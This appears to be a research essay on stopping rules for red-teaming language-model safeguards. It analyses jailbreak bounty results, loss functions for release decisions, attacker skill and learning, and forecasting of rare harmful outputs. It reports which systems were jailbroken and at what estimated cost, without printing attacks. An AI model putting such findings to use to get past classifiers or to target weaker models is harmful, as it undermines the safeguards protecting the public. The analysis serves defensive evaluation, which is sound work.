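| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Total payouts | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |

The public challenge had more people but fewer hours, so the amount of effort doesn't explain the different result. It also had fewer questions, all on one subject, and an automatic grader that told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. It probably used the less strict classifiers. Because the challenge tested a similar system under conditions that were easier for attackers, its result doesn't prove that the private test's result was wrong.

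### What the private result was worth

Suppose each active participant in the private bounty counts as one attempt, with a uniform prior on the chance p that a participant finds a universal jailbreak. After n clean participants, the chance that at least one of the next m succeeds is

m/(n + m + 1)

With n = 183 and m = 339, the chance is 65 percent. It is 44 percent if each hour counts as an attempt instead. Someone using the uniform prior would have had no reason to be surprised when the public challenge produced a universal jailbreak.

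The prior that puts half its probability on p = 0 does much worse. After 183 clean participants, it gives the public challenge about a 1 in 285 chance of success. This single event is strong evidence against a strong initial belief that nobody could break the system, but it can't show which prior is right in general.

The two priors also lead to opposite decisions. In the release example, the exposure, K, is $1 billion and the cost of holding, H, is $1 million. Under the uniform prior, the posterior mean is 1/185 and the expected loss from releasing is $5.4 million, so the developer should hold. With half the prior on p = 0, the expected loss from releasing is about $29,000, so the developer should release.

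Under the uniform prior, the developer should also stop testing. The bounty paid out about $520 per active participant. Releasing the model would become better than holding it after 999 clean participants, and trying to reach that number would take 312 more participants on average and cost about $162,000. That is more than the roughly $87,000 that learning p exactly would be worth. At these invented prices, the right decision after the private phase was to hold the model and stop trying to certify it.

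### A failure that spreads

The same calculation produces an absurd result after the public challenge. Pooling the two phases gives one success among 522 participants, which lowers the posterior mean from 0.54 to 0.38 percent. The estimated loss from releasing the system therefore falls, even though someone now knows how to break it.

The mistake is to charge for each attacker who finds a jailbreak independently. One person can publish a universal jailbreak and everybody else can copy it. A better loss function has a single large loss, J, which the developer suffers if anyone finds one. After n clean participants, with m attackers expected after release, the expected loss of releasing is J × m/(n + m + 1), and release beats holding only if

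n > m × (J/H − 1) − 1

If J is $10 million and only 339 people attack the released system, the developer needs 3,051 clean participants. If 10,000 people attack it, the developer needs about 90,000, far more than any bounty is likely to recruit.

J depends on how quickly the developer can respond. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, but points out that in normal use it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them. If the developer can fix weaknesses fast enough, J may be small enough to accept even when a jailbreak is almost certain.

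### The same pattern in later systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four versions of the classifiers. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. This definition partly meets Willison's objection because it includes jailbreaks that aren't universal.

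| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap screening classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system, screening by the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

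Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four, but the evidence for this is thin. If it had the same true rate as the earlier classifiers, there would still be about a 15 percent chance that it accounted for at most one of their 14 combined finds. The evidence that it is more robust than the two systems in between is even weaker.

The zero in the third row also depended on who was attacking. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A team that treated each of the 569,000 queries as an attempt would have estimated the expected loss of releasing at about $1,800, with K at $1 billion and a uniform prior. That estimate didn't cover the experts' attacks, because it assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the bounty's.

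Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model with extra safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a public bounty of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours. It produced two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, and no universal one. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and it returned on 1 July.

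The bounty's finding that no universal jailbreak was within easy reach may still have been correct. In September Anthropic said it had no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that is powerful, broad, and easy to find and use. But a less serious jailbreak took the model off the market for almost three weeks. A developer's loss function should include the loss from such a withdrawal, which has little to do with how much harm the jailbreak did.

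Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the repair, a new classifier, blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Someone who tries many times may still get through.

### Attackers who learn

All of these calculations give every attempt the same chance of success, but the chance doesn't appear to have been constant in the public challenge. All four winners finished in the last two of its seven days, which would happen only 0.7 percent of the time if each had been equally likely to finish on any day. Some delay was inevitable because participants had to work through eight questions, and the cash prizes Anthropic added on the third day may have drawn in more effort. Still, the most likely explanation is that people got better with practice.

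The discovery times fit this explanation. The four jailbreaks that got every question answered on the earlier classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the finders' own reports. The one that did so on the second system took 100 hours. Total hours are therefore not enough to judge a campaign. If a jailbreak takes a good attacker 30 hours to develop, a hundred people working ten hours each would produce 1,000 clean hours without testing the system for it, while twenty people working 50 hours each might well find it. Participants averaged about 11 hours in the public challenge and about 26 in the private bounty.

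The automated red team that Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built in *CART* also learns as it runs. It tries many kinds of risk, then spends more of its attempts on those that have produced failures. It found more failures than a fixed set of prompts on every model where they could compare the two. They warn that its failure rate describes what the search finds rather than how often failures occur in use. The rate therefore can't serve as p in a loss calculation, for much the same reason that a fuzzer's learning distorts estimates of residual risk.

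### Attackers who differ in skill

Differences in skill do little harm to the calculation if the team counts people and later attackers resemble those it recruited. A participant drawn at random has some overall chance of success, whether everyone is equally good or one person in 200 is brilliant. The calculation becomes less reliable if the team counts queries, because running a thousand queries from one weak attacker doesn't make the team more likely to have tested a strong one. It also becomes less reliable if stronger attackers arrive after release.

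In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another to measure how much an attacker's ability matters. They removed the safety training from 22 models so the models would agree to attack, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

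For a given target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

ln(success rate / (1 − success rate)) = a + b × gap

The gap is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the target's, both in log-odds. The researchers fit a and b separately for each target. The best attacker scored about 62 percent. Attack success fell slowly as targets' scores approached that level and quickly once they passed it. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training.

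A clean run can therefore mean that the model is safe or that the red team is weaker than the model. Suppose b is 2 for some target (an invented value) and its red team is as capable as a model that scores 62 percent. An attacker who scores 82 percent is one unit higher in log-odds, so its odds of success are e², or about 7.4, times as high. With K at $1 billion, H at $1 million and a uniform prior, the developer would need roughly 7,400 clean attempts before releasing, instead of 999.

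The gap also grows after release, because attackers get better models while the target stays the same. A clean run therefore becomes weaker evidence over time. The developer should probably repeat the campaign whenever a much stronger attacking model becomes available.

It looks premature to forecast, as Panfilov and colleagues also do, that human red teams will become steadily less effective as models overtake them. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's summary of OpenAI's report, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, and developed some of them within hours. The forecast covers attackers who see only a model's answers and have no special tools, but experts are not limited in that way.

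What testers find depends on their access as well as their skill. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that testers could attack the others separately. Most criminals would have none of this access, so a jailbreak found with it may overstate the immediate danger. But if testers with this access found no jailbreak, that would be much stronger evidence of safety than the same result from an ordinary bounty.

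### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Besides recording whether a query worked, a red team can estimate how likely it is to work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that exact query shows the harmful behaviour. A query that has never worked might have a probability of one in 10,000 or one in a billion, and the difference matters once the model answers millions of queries.

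Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the highest ones they have seen. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ should fall roughly in a straight line at the top end. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. If the line has slope a (a negative number) and intercept b, the score exceeded by one query in n is

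ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1 percent above one in 10,000. Along the fitted line, −ln p shrinks by a third each time the query becomes ten times rarer:

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
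| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

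Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating any answers. A smaller experiment checked whether answers contained a key piece of information anywhere, which is closer to what a red team wants to know. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5, but each query needed 100 to 500 sampled answers. Jones and colleagues suggested reducing the number of samples with importance sampling, the method that Angell and colleagues later tested.

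The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model. They also never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the number of test queries, while a popular model answers billions of queries. The method deals well with failures that small tests miss because they use too few queries, but not with failures that experts find by writing better attacks.

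### Replacing the constant rate

The forecast can go straight into the loss function for a failure that spreads. If the model answers n queries, and query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), for i from 1 to n

The developer should release if J times the expected value of this chance is below H.

In the example, averaging over the whole fitted line gives a mean elicitation probability of about 1.3 in a million. More than 90 percent of that mean comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, which a test of 1,000 queries would mostly miss. The next table compares the forecast with the constant-rate model after 1,000 clean attempts, with H again set at $1 million.

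| Queries after release | Chance of a harmful answer, constant rate with uniform prior | Chance of a harmful answer, forecast | Largest J at which to release, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99% | 12% | $8.0 million |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 74% | $1.4 million |

The forecast is much less pessimistic because the team has measured how close each query came to working, whereas under the constant-rate model it knows only that every query failed.

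The forecast may be badly wrong, so the expected loss should allow for error. When Jones and colleagues forecast this kind of overall risk from 1,000 queries, the average error was a factor of about 20. If the true mean is equally likely to be as forecast, 20 times lower or 20 times higher, the chance of a harmful answer in 100,000 queries rises from 12 to 35 percent, and the largest acceptable J falls to $2.8 million. The chance rises because an underestimate can add far more to the risk than an overestimate takes away.

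To allow for skill, the developer can split the queries by who sends them. If group g sends n_g queries with a mean elicitation probability of m_g, the expected loss of releasing is

J × (1 − Π(1 − m_g)^(n_g)), over all groups g

If experts who succeed once in 1,000 tries add 1,000 queries to the 100,000 ordinary ones, the chance of a harmful answer rises from 12 to 68 percent. The experts send 1 percent of the queries but account for most of the risk. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend much of it estimating the experts' success rate, even though each expert attempt costs more.

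### How campaigns end now

Developers rarely explain why a campaign stopped when it did. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four key steps: choosing the testers, deciding which versions of the model they get, giving them instructions and tools, and turning the results into evaluations. The list doesn't include deciding when to stop.

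Many campaigns end after a fixed amount of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack from the model alone, though in four sessions they completed one with help from a weaker model. Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and produced nothing an attacker could use. Anthropic's own automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model per run. Anthropic doesn't explain why these amounts were enough.

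Seventy-four hours is short compared with the earlier bounties. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing the production version of the classifiers. At that rate, a 74-hour test would find no high-risk jailbreaks about 96 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because that bounty concerned weapons of mass destruction and Trajectory Labs tested cyberattacks with a small professional team.

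Other campaigns end because the model is about to launch. Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes get days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share one connection with a usage cap, so they run out of queries as well as time. A stopping rule doesn't help if testing ends before the rule would apply.

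OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after a series of red-teaming rounds that had all found vulnerabilities. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks AISI had reported and blocked them before launch. If there had been only three rounds, a uniform prior on the chance that a round succeeds would give the next round an 80 percent chance of success, though the fixes may have lowered it. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that old jailbreaks no longer worked and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The search for new attacks has no natural end, unlike retesting a list of old ones.

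In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably, which is closer to a stopping criterion. It found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

Attackers differ, so a developer using such a figure needs to estimate how many would spend more than $14,000 and how much harm they would do. The figure is a modest lower limit, since Anthropic offered $20,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak and had a winner within days. A criminal group that expects to earn millions from ransomware could easily spend more.
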